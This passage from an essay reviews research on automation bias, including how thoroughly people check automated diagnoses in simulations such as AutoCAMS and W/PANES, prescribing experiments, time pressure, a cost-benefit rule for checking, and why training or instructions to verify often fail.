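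The conference abstracts may be unintentionally misleading, since they are only a paragraph long and may have been written before the final analysis. The abstract of the 1998 paper reports the lack of a significant effect before it reports the correlation. Still, someone who read only the conference abstracts or the 2009 article could easily conclude that holding pilots accountable had made them check more.

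Reviews can also miss the pilot study altogether. Wilkins's 2019 review of research on accountability and automation found only two experiments, neither of them the pilot study. Both had found that accountable participants performed differently.

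## Do people check more thoroughly when the task is harder?

A pharmacist who opens the drug reference for every prescription but reads only the first line of each entry checks often but not thoroughly. The accountability experiments mainly examined how often people checked. Other researchers have measured thoroughness in simulations, though without leading participants to expect an interview. Participants checked somewhat more when there was more to check, but usually not enough to match the increase.

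### How to measure verification depth

Much of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on and an automated aid offers a diagnosis. The participant has to order the right repair, and can first check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

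Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Few real control rooms work like this, but it lets the computer record which readings someone opened before ordering a repair. In the 1999 W/PANES experiment, the gauges were always in view, so there was no record of which ones participants looked at.

A person needs to open certain readings to tell whether the diagnosis is right. Verification depth is the percentage of those readings that they opened. Someone who needs five readings and opens three of them has a depth of 60%, and opening unrelated readings as well would not change the score.

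At a depth of 60%, the chance of catching a mistake can differ from 60%. Suppose a person opens three of the five readings at random. If only one reading contradicts the aid, they have a 60% chance of opening it, but if two do, they have a 90% chance of opening at least one. Even then, one reading by itself may not reveal the mistake, because telling similar faults apart in AutoCAMS depends on how the readings relate to each other.

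The score also depends on which readings count as needed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish readings that are useful for checking a diagnosis from the smaller set that is strictly necessary. If only three of the five useful readings in the example are necessary, the same three clicks could cover 60% of the useful readings and 100% of the necessary ones. Over three blocks of work in their experiment, participants opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A researcher who tracked only the useful readings might have concluded that participants were getting careless, when they were mostly learning which readings they could skip.

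### Checking more often without checking more thoroughly

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin group found that experiencing an aid's failures can change how often people look around without changing how deeply they check. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail. During training, half of the students also experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. The analysis covered 23 students because one ignored the instructions.

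In the main session, students who had experienced the missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was reporting no faults, compared with 14 among the other students. The extra monitoring seems to have helped. The first time the aid missed a fault in that session, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. But when the aid offered a diagnosis, the two groups checked it equally thoroughly, opening an average of 60% of the relevant readings.

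An earlier experiment by the group, also with 24 participants, had the opposite result. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Bahner and colleagues report that those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. They apparently learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses but did not become more careful in general. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, and Manzey and colleagues report that these people had generally not checked its diagnoses properly.

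In the experiment with missed alarms, 74% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis. None of the students in this experiment had seen the aid misdiagnose anything before, which may partly explain why the figure was so much higher. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, those who later caught the mistake opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who missed it opened 49%. These groups had only about 6 and 17 people, and the careful students may also have understood the system better. Still, the difference suggests that depth of checking is worth measuring, because the two groups did not differ in how closely they monitored the system between alarms.

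The same could be true of accountability. An interview might make someone look at the instruments more often and still leave each look shallow.

### A hard task or a hard check?

"Difficulty" can mean how hard a task is or how hard its answer is to check, and these can differ. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Asking a translation app what a menu says is easy, but a diner who can't read the language has no easy way to check the translation. Researchers call the difficulty of checking an aid "verification complexity". It grows with the amount of information a person has to gather and the work of putting it together.

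People have more reason to want help with a harder task, since they would do worse alone. They can also have more reason to check that help, at least if they suspect that the aid is less accurate on the cases they find hard. By this reasoning, people should check advice on harder tasks at least as thoroughly as advice on easier ones.

If people are cognitive misers, who avoid mental effort when they can, they should instead check less when checking takes more effort, and drop the most laborious steps first. In real work, hard tasks are often also hard to check, so people have reasons to check both more and less. A doctor with a puzzling patient has more reason to doubt the computer's suggestion than a doctor with a routine case, but would also have to compare it with more test results to check it.

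### What happened when a check needed more steps

Manzey and colleagues tested whether how thoroughly people check automated advice depends on how complex the checking is. They trained 56 engineering students for several hours, made sure they could identify every fault, and split them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses but different amounts of help with the repair. The simplest aid left the repair procedure to the student, another listed the steps, and the most automated one carried them out once the student agreed.

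The experimenters told the students with aids to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aids then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, so the researchers could measure many routine checks. Some faults took more steps to confirm than others. The most complex ones required students to intervene in the system and watch how it responded, as a mechanic might rev an engine to locate a noise.

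| What a complete check required | Average depth | Steps completed (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% | 1.95 of 2 |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% | 3.3 of 3.5 |
| Two readings and two interventions | 91.1% | 3.6 of 4 |

Depth fell as checks became more complex, as the effort explanation predicts. But students still did nearly twice as much checking for the most complex faults as for the simplest (last column). Their checking increased with the need for it, but not quite in proportion. Whether people check "more" or "less" on harder cases can therefore depend on whether checking is measured in steps or percentages.

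The pattern of skipped steps also supports the effort explanation. The three aided groups were about equally thorough for the simple and moderately complex faults, but students with the most automated aid checked less thoroughly than the others for the most complex ones. Most of them still opened the readings, which takes a click, but they tended to leave out the interventions, which take more work. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to operate the system by hand after ordering a repair, and may have carried the habit of not doing so into their checks. If so, how much other work an aid takes over can affect how thoroughly people check it.

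The drop from 97.6% to 91.1% of steps completed can matter because a check with even one missing step may not settle the question. If students had skipped each step independently of the others, they would have completed about 95% of the simplest checks and about 69% of the most complex. The true gap was probably smaller, because skipped steps tend to cluster in the same people and the same checks. An average of 91% could come from everyone occasionally missing a step or from a few people hardly checking at all.

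These students had just finished their training and had been clearly told to check, so the depth of their checks started close to the maximum. People who have used an aid for years without such reminders might skip more of a complex check. The experiment also doesn't show whether the shallower checks let more mistakes through, because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. Between 36% and 50% of each aided group followed that diagnosis, including some who had inspected everything they needed to.

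Experience with the aid affected depth of checking about as much as complexity did. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave some students a wrong diagnosis at the start of a two-hour session. These students later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students whose aid had been right so far. The difference lasted for the whole session, even though the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses after the wrong one. A fair comparison of depth on easy and hard cases therefore requires that people have seen the aid fail equally often on both.

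### More medicines to prescribe

Medical prescribing can be harder in a different way, because there are more checks to do even though each one stays much the same. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe lists of medicines for imaginary patients. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. They could look up any medicine in a reference built into the prescribing program.

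The simpler cases had three medicines. The complex ones had eight, along with more symptoms, test results and other details that could make a medicine unsafe. In some cases the program warned about the dangerous medicine, and in others it wrongly warned about a safe one instead. For comparison, students also handled cases with the warnings turned off.

| Error | Three medicines | Eight medicines |
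|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, warnings off | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, program gave no warning of it | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe medicine after a false alarm | 69.2% | 64.2% |

The program's failures led to many errors, but complexity made no significant difference to any of these errors. One possible reason is that the dangerous medicine wasn't much harder to spot in the complex cases. With the warnings off, students missed it about as often on long lists as on short ones. Lyell and colleagues accept that the difference between their simple and complex cases may have been too small.

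Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier monitoring experiment. In its easier version, people watched gauges with clearly marked danger zones. In the harder version, people saw only raw numbers, had to remember the limits for four kinds of measurement, and performed worse. This suggests that making each check more demanding does more harm than adding more checks of the same kind, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. Difficulty doesn't always increase overreliance. In a study of general practitioners that Lyell and colleagues also cite, harder cases made the doctors less accurate on their own but no more likely to follow wrong advice.

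### Opening the reference and reading it

Students may have checked differently even though their error rates were similar. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) examined the computer logs from the prescribing experiment. They recorded whether students opened the reference entry for the relevant medicine and what share of their time they spent reading entries.

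Students were about as likely to open the crucial entry in complex cases as in simple ones. But the share of time they spent reading references fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that students may have been trying to keep the extra work manageable.

The fall looks less dramatic in seconds. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds, of which students spent roughly 55 seconds reading. The median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds, with roughly 63 seconds of reading. Per medicine on the list, reading time dropped from about 18 seconds to 8. These figures are approximate because the reading shares come from about half of the cases, those in which students opened at least one entry and the timing data were usable, while the medians cover more cases. As in the AutoCAMS results, total checking rose a little while the amount to check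 rose much more.

Reading less per medicine isn't necessarily careless. A student who already knows that paracetamol is safe for a patient doesn't need to look it up, and a longer list probably contains more such medicines. Typing in five more prescriptions also takes time, which lowers the share of time spent reading even if someone reads as carefully as before. Complexity made no difference to whether students opened the entry they needed, which is closer to the Berlin measure of depth.

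Both measures are imperfect, because an entry counts as checked even if the student closes it at once, and a long reading time may mean a slow reader rather than a careful one. Still, students who prescribed the dangerous medicine had spent a somewhat smaller share of their time on references than those who caught the error (24.7% against 28.4%), so time seems to partly reflect how well students checked.

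### Is mental load the reason?

Researchers once generally thought automation bias arises only when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found it in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the aid was complicated to check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to be associated with the mental load of making the decision, whether that load comes from one demanding task or several easier ones.

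This would explain why a doctor with one patient and a pilot with four displays can make similar mistakes. But the review combined studies that reported automation bias in very different ways, and few of them tested whether people did significantly worse with the aid than without it. The tasks in which bias appeared also differed in ways other than verification complexity. For example, diagnosis usually requires expertise, and people without enough of it may defer to an aid even when its advice is easy to check.

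The study of prescribing students is a more direct test. The students found the complex cases more mentally demanding. But Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera explain that, in a separate analysis, students who missed dangerous medicines unexpectedly reported less mental load than those who caught them. Mental load did not differ between students who followed false alarms and those who didn't.

People who checked more thoroughly probably reported more load because checking is itself a large part of the load. If overload stopped people from checking, we would expect those who reported more load to have checked less. A student who compares a medicine with a patient's allergies, kidney results and other prescriptions will find the case more demanding than one who waits for the computer's warning. Load may therefore discourage people from starting a check, even though those who do check report the most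 load afterwards. To separate these effects, researchers would need to add load that doesn't come from the checking itself, for instance by making people remember a list of numbers, and then measure how thoroughly they check.

### Does accountability help more with harder checks?

The main findings of the accountability experiments from 1996 and 2000 describe checking overall and don't separate easy events from hard ones, so they don't show whether a student who expects to justify an accuracy score would also complete a long check. The pilots caught some misloaded clearances more often than others, but those clearances differed in importance, and it isn't clear that they differed in how hard they were to check.

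W/PANES also gives students little opportunity to vary how thoroughly they check, because one look at the map or a gauge is usually enough to confirm a directive. The exception is a directive to press the reset button, which requires checking three gauges. Comparing how students check reset directives and single-gauge directives would be a simple way to find out whether accountable students check more thoroughly as well as more often.

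One experiment comes close to varying accountability and difficulty together. In *Check the box!*, participants used an AI system to help select job applicants. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, told others that the system made errors, and gave a control group neither message. They also varied how much the system aggregated the applicants' data. They measured how long participants spent on each level of information, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

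The effect of the messages did not depend significantly on how the data were aggregated. In the first task, participants in the responsibility group clicked on the third level of information an average of 1.8 times, compared with 1.7 in the control group. Those who had been told about the system's errors clicked 3.1 times, though individuals varied a great deal. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the effect of responsibility between types of display.

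The comparison is also loose because the experiment varied responsibility rather than accountability. Clicks and page visits measure how active participants were, but researchers can't use them to judge how thoroughly participants checked unless they also establish which pages each participant needed to see.

The kind of accountability might matter more as checks get longer. A student who expects only the question "Did you check?" can open one reading and truthfully answer yes, even though that is half of a two-reading check and only a fifth of a five-reading one. A student who expects to explain which readings ruled out the other possible faults has a reason to open all of them. This is a prediction from the research on process accountability, and AutoCAMS would be well suited to testing it because researchers could compare the student's explanation with the log.

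## How much speed does checking cost, and when is it worth it?

Reading an instrument before acting takes time, so whether accountability should increase checking depends on how long a check takes and how much trouble it prevents. The accountability experiments provide little direct information about this trade-off. The main findings of the 2000 experiment concern checks and errors, and the 1996 summary by Mosier and colleagues gives no response times for the people who felt accountable and checked more. The W/PANES task itself provides better clues, as do recent experiments that varied how much time or how much reason for care people had when using AI advice.

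### What a look costs in W/PANES

The eight flights in the 1999 experiment lasted about 4,000 seconds in total. If checking a directive took four seconds, which is a guess and probably too high for a glance across a 14-inch screen, checking all 94 directives would take 376 seconds, or about 9% of the flying time. Participants would still have time to respond within the ten seconds allowed for a gauge, so checking might affect their tracking more than their gauge responses.

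Checking may have hurt the students' tracking only slightly, though. The students with the aid missed so many unannounced events that they were presumably looking at the map and gauges less than the students without it, yet Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to improve tracking. Perhaps reading the aid's messages used up the time saved, or perhaps a look at a gauge is too short to disturb tracking. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

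Catching events the aid fails to announce takes far more checking than catching its wrong directives, because it requires constant scanning. To be sure of seeing a gauge in its red zone, a student must look at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the eight flights. The aid failed to announce only four gauge events, so that is about 100 looks for each one caught, compared with about 16 checks for each wrong directive.

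The students' effort ratings do not reveal how hard they tried to check, because the questions asked only about tracking better and responding faster.

### What people do with more time, or less

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) measured speed more directly, in an experiment where people made diagnoses with and without AI support. The support made them faster whether the stakes were low or high. But among people with the support, those facing higher stakes took 0.44 standard deviations longer than those facing lower stakes. Higher stakes are not the same as accountability, but both give people a reason to be careful. The two groups trusted the AI about equally, so distrust doesn't seem to explain the extra time.

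It is less clear that the extra time helped. When stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, with the odds roughly tripling for each unit of time in the analysis. When stakes were high, this relationship nearly disappeared. Longer decisions were also less likely to end in a correct switch to the AI's answer. These are correlations, and people take longer over hard cases, which may explain some of the pattern. But they suggest that an employer who makes staff more cautious might get slower decisions without many more corrections.

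*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined the effect of time pressure in computational pathology, where software helps to analyse images of tissue. The 28 participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 on a normalised score without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a modest increase of slightly less than half a standard deviation. This isn't necessarily bad, because giving advice more weight is an improvement when the advice is better than one's own judgement. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so confidence may be a poor guide to when a check is unnecessary.

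*Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as well established that time pressure increases reliance on AI, citing seven earlier papers. In its experiment, 40 people built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. The experiment tests a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to the people with less time. This is a reasonable way to test a measure, but it assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it can't provide independent evidence of that effect.

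The results are mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. It also describes an experiment in which, under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation before making an initial decision responded faster than those who saw it afterward, with similar accuracy.

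These results make sense if time pressure pushes people towards whatever is quickest. Reconsidering takes time, so people who have already decided may stick with their first answer when hurried. If they see the aid's answer first, they can save time by accepting it. Accepting is also the quick option in W/PANES, so we expect students in a hurry to check less.

Outside the laboratory, time pressure often comes from management. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and scarce time lead people to accept a system's output routinely instead of scrutinizing it. On this view, people rely on the system partly out of bias and partly because their working conditions make it rational. The commentary adds that people get worse at detecting errors over time, especially when the drawbacks of questioning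 the system outweigh the benefits they expect. If so, targets that discourage checking could also make people less able to do it.

### A simple rule for when to check

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs, on average. It saves something only when the aid is wrong and the check reveals the mistake. We can write this as:

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Here *r* is the aid's reliability, so 1 − *r* is the chance that it is wrong. *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an error, and *c* is the time a check takes. To compare the two sides, we need *L* and *c* in the same units, so in the example below *L* is the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid one error.

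Suppose an aid is right 94% of the time, as in W/PANES. The other values here are illustrative. If a check takes 4 seconds and catches 80% of errors, and an error is as bad as losing 100 seconds, then a check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.8 seconds. That is slightly more than the 4 seconds it takes, so checking is worth it.

| Situation (illustrative) | Average saving per check | Cost per check | Worth checking? |
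|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4.8 | 4 | Yes |
| Time matters twice as much | 4.8 | 8 | No |
| Errors matter twice as much | 9.6 | 4 | Yes |
| The aid is right 99% of the time | 0.8 | 4 | No |
| A check catches only half of the errors | 3.0 | 4 | No |

When time matters twice as much, a four-second check counts as much as an eight-second check did before, and not checking becomes the better choice. The answer is the same if the check stays at 4 seconds and an error counts as only 50 seconds, because checking then saves 2.4 seconds, less than the check takes. The case for checking becomes much stronger when errors matter twice as much.

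Accountability may have changed the students' checking in the 2000 experiment in roughly this way. Having to justify their speed made each second matter more to them, and having to justify their accuracy made each error matter more. For the tracking group, the drawback of a check was how far the circle drifted in the meantime.

The example is deliberately close to the borderline, but real cases may not be. If an error loses 10,000 seconds, checking saves 480 seconds on average and remains the best choice even if time matters twice as much. Accountability for speed should therefore do the most damage where checking is only just worthwhile. Where errors are very serious, people who followed the rule would keep checking even with a demanding speed target, but people under such a target may well not follow it.

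### Do people weigh costs like this?

The students in the 1999 experiment do not seem to have calculated very carefully. They underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that about 82% of its directives were correct. With that figure and the other illustrative values, the average saving rises to about 14.5 seconds per check, more than three times the time a check takes, yet they still followed most of the wrong directives. They may not have cared much about errors in a simulation, since at their estimated reliability checking stops being worthwhile if an error matters less to them than losing about 28 seconds. Or they may have got into the habit early of following the aid and thought about its reliability only when they filled in the questionnaire.

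There is better evidence that people weigh costs when all the information is in front of them. In one of Skitka's studies, participants imagined that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about whether to shut down a nuclear reactor, with either one recommending the shutdown. Participants generally favoured shutting the reactor down, and much more strongly when wrongly leaving it running could release radioactivity than when it posed no health risk. The reliability of the recommending source did not affect this preference.

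Their answers also show that L can have more than one value. Shutting down a healthy reactor costs money and leaves some people without electricity, while failing to shut down an overheating one could harm a whole community. So a worker might sensibly obey every shutdown warning immediately but check carefully before believing an "all clear".

### Making checks cheaper

Designers can often change how long a check takes, which this section has so far treated as fixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify its answer.

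The main example is a maze. If an AI system reports that a maze has a way out, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the system also highlights a route, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers quickly and spend time on the mazes where the route is wrong. In principle, the person and the system can do better together than either could alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person. However, a faulty route shows only that the system made a mistake, because the maze may still have another way out.

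Most explanations don't help people verify the AI's answer. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that most influenced its prediction, but a judge can't use that list to find out whether the prediction is true. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judge that the explanation enabled verification, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the other 24, people with AI either didn't outperform both or did so equally well without the explanation.

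The pattern is striking, but the people who decided which explanations enabled verification also developed their theory to make sense of these same studies. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results. The idea is still plausible and fits the rule well. Without interviewing anyone, cutting the time a check takes from four seconds to one has the same effect on the decision as making errors four times as important.

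### Can it be rational to check rarely?

The table implies that if an aid is right 99% of the time, a four-second check isn't worth making. A person who therefore doesn't check will miss every mistake the aid makes, and an investigator who looks only at those mistakes may call the person complacent.

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that someone monitoring several things should look less often at the one that rarely fails. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will then sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so a missed failure does not prove they were watching badly.

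The fact that an automated aid is usually right is a good reason not to judge people by a single miss, but it doesn't show that any particular person checked enough. The same argument could excuse almost any amount of neglect. To decide whether someone checked too little, we need to compare how much they checked with a standard for how much they should have checked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people using automation with constant, high reliability had monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite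 of what one would expect from growing complacency. The results therefore support part of each view, since the monitoring was poor but complacency doesn't seem to have been the reason.

The model also implies that people should monitor equally often whatever the automation's reliability. This can be consistent with the simple rule, in which reliability changes the decision only when it crosses a threshold. With the illustrative values, checking is worthwhile for any aid that is right less than 95% of the time, so the best choice is the same at 60% reliability as at 90%.

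Jovchevski and colleagues are less forgiving of skipped checks than Moray and Inagaki. They use the term "weak automation bias" for following an aid without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and consider it plausibly negligent. But people don't know whether there is contrary evidence until they look. Someone who skips 100 checks and is wrong once has behaved the same way each time, so it would be odd to call only the wrong decision negligent.

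Much of the disagreement disappears if "readily accessible" means that a check is very quick. With the other values unchanged, a half-second glance is worth making even if the aid is right 99% of the time. The harm an error would do matters just as much. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have looked at five other indicators first, which is worth a few seconds when the alternative may be losing an engine in flight. High reliability is a much better reason for a student to skip a laborious check in a game.

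### The cost of overriding good advice

The simple rule leaves out the errors that checking can cause. People who check sometimes misread an instrument or talk themselves out of a correct answer. With a reliable aid, they have many chances to do this because nearly all the advice they check is right.

Suppose that, in the example, checking leads someone to reject 2% of correct advice, and that each such mistake loses as much time as following wrong advice. This adds 0.94 × 0.02 × 100, or about 1.9 seconds per check. Each check then uses an average of 5.9 seconds and saves 4.8, so it is better not to check. The same is true even if the error rate is 1%. A remedy that makes people check more could therefore leave them worse off if it also makes them slightly too suspicious. An experiment that counts only wrong directives followed would not detect this.

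Some evidence suggests that people do become too suspicious. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, about 280 participants made loan decisions with advice from an AI system, a conventional decision aid or a person. Those who had experienced a failure departed from the advice by about 50% more than those who had seen only correct recommendations. Both groups rated the support as less reliable than it had been. The effect was small compared with the differences between individuals, and some wariness after a mistake is reasonable. But if the adviser is still nearly always right, most departures will be from good advice.

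Distrust can also make people take over too early. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites research in which people who trusted automation less intervened sooner. It also cites evidence that people tend to rely on their own decisions even after feedback that the automation performed better. Distrust also affects work outside the laboratory. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found clinicians who dismissed alerts or scrutinised AI output more heavily because they distrusted it, although ten of the studies showed over-reliance, confirmation bias or automation bias. In some studies, trust collapsed after an error even though the system was still performing as well as expected.

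Accountability could make overchecking more likely if the interviewer judges people by outcomes. Fok and Weld note that researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as agreeing with an AI system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. By this definition, following a wrong recommendation is always inappropriate, even if checking wasn't worth the time given what the person knew. Fok and Weld propose separating "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance.

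Employees who expect to be judged on outcomes have a personal reason to check more than the rule recommends. They take the blame if they skip a check and the aid is wrong, but nobody is likely to ask about the seconds they lose by checking when it is right. A hospital that interviews staff only after a wrong prescription would encourage this defensive checking. Staff would have less reason to check every recommendation if the hospital also sampled cases in which nothing went wrong and asked what people knew when they decided whether to check.

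## Why can people be told to check, or even check, and still follow wrong advice?

Telling people to check an automated aid has had disappointing results, although it is the most obvious remedy for automation bias and takes much less effort than interviewing them afterwards. In the W/PANES experiment with 144 students, ordering them to verify, showing them an on-screen "Verify" prompt and giving them a partner all failed to reduce errors significantly. Only training about the errors themselves helped. People who do check can still miss the mistake. In simulations of a spacecraft's life-support system, about half of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to reject it.

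### What training about the errors changed

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that training students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The experimenters told these students that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. They also told them to prevent errors by watching the map and gauges even when the aid announced nothing and by verifying every directive it gave.

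Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true reduction between 0.4 and 2.1 directives. Skitka reports that these students also did better than students who were simply told that they must verify, but the same calculation for that comparison gives a range from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about 1.7. The training as a whole therefore seems to have helped, but it is less clear that the explanation added much to the order to verify.

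If the training helped, it may be because it gave students a reason to check. A student who has only been told "you must verify" could decide that the order is a formality after seeing the aid get one directive after another right. Knowing that people in this position tend to stop checking might help students notice when they start to do it themselves. But the training also made it fairly obvious which errors the researchers were counting. Some students may have checked because they had guessed the purpose of the experiment, a motive that would not last long in a real job. The students flew soon after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months.

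Even the trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives. The training also made no difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. Trained students may remember to check when the aid gives a directive, but they have no such reminder when it fails to announce an event.

A partner should have been most useful for these unannounced events. If each student missed about 31% of them and two students watched independently, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time. Crews would then have averaged about 0.6 omission errors, far fewer than they made. The second student's multiplication problems may have interfered with monitoring.

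The "Verify" prompt appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so students could not use it to decide which ones to check more closely.

### Pilots did not benefit from the training

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a companion study of 48 professional pilots in 2001. None of the training or instructions reduced the pilots' errors. The best predictors of their performance were their results on a separate control flight and the importance of each event. The phantom memories of an engine fire also persisted, even though two people in the cockpit could have corrected each other about which warning signs had appeared.

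Reviews sometimes merge the two studies and give the impression that training about automation bias works for aircrews. In the studies, only students benefited, and only when directives were wrong.

The pilot study also doesn't rule out that such training helps pilots as much as it helped students. According to Skitka, the study used only two-person crews, so 48 pilots would make 24 crews. If the researchers divided them equally among three kinds of training, as they did the students, each group had eight crews. The study would then have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one among students.

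### When a complete check misses the mistake

The click records from AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, help separate people who skipped the evidence from people who opened it and still got the diagnosis wrong. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students used an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen followed it, although 11 of them had opened all the information they needed to discover the mistake. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students working without an aid identified it correctly.

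Of the students who made a complete check before deciding, 11 still missed the mistake and at most 24 caught it, so complete checks failed at least 31% of the time (11 of 35). In the simple rule for when to check, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error. Here it was at most 69%, even for complete checks.

Spending longer on a decision did not obviously help either. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, students using its most automated version took 20.9 seconds on average to order a repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 36% of the faster group followed it, compared with 43% and 50% of the two slower groups. Each group had only 14 students, so these percentages could easily differ by chance.

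### Looking without taking it in

The time students spent on each reading may help explain why some missed the aid's mistake. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its mistake spent about as long on each reading as students who would miss it. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were "looking but not seeing". They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. A driver who glances in the mirror out of habit and then pulls out in front of a motorbike may have made the same kind of error.

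Noticing the mistake probably caused the longer reading times, rather than the reverse, because students who saw something odd stopped to think about it. The other students' pace didn't change, which suggests they didn't see the contradiction. If they had seen it and decided to trust the aid anyway, we would expect at least some hesitation.

Manzey and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the crucial readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, for different reasons:

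| What the computer log and the student's answers showed | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all, but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all and knew that they contradicted the aid | 1 |

Of the four who could not report the readings correctly, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. They would have seen this if the aid had been right, but the flow was much lower. The fourth could not recall an important relation between two readings, although he had opened both, according to the log. The student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

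The students' false reports of normal nitrogen flow resemble the pilots' memories of fire signs that were never there. In both cases, people remembered seeing what the automated message had led them to expect. The evidence from the students is stronger in one way, because the log shows that the correct reading had been on their screen moments earlier.

However, a log of clicks doesn't show where someone looked. A student who has practised a routine might click through it without looking at every number, which would be closer to not checking than to looking without seeing. Recording eye movements would help to separate these explanations. Some students may also have taken in the low reading and misremembered it after committing to the diagnosis, although there was little time for that to happen.

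Four students are too few to estimate how common this kind of inattention is. Complete checks also seem to have worked much better in the second experiment, with only five known failures. But across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed, so incomplete checking explains less than half of the errors.

### Seeing the aid fail

The researchers had warned all of these students to check every diagnosis. In the second experiment, half of them also saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. When it made another mistake at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Seeing the aid fail early seems to have kept some students from following wrong advice when the warning alone would not have.

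Among students in the longer version of the session, trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed nearly complete. People can therefore regain trust in an aid without going back to checking it less, at least over a couple of hours.

This fits reasonably well with the training result from W/PANES. Students who had learned about the aid's errors or had seen it fail had a concrete reason to expect that a check might find something. Someone who expects every reading to agree with the aid has less reason to pay attention to the readings. Staging a few failures during training might help an employer more than adding another reminder to the screen.

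### Doctors who made up their own minds first

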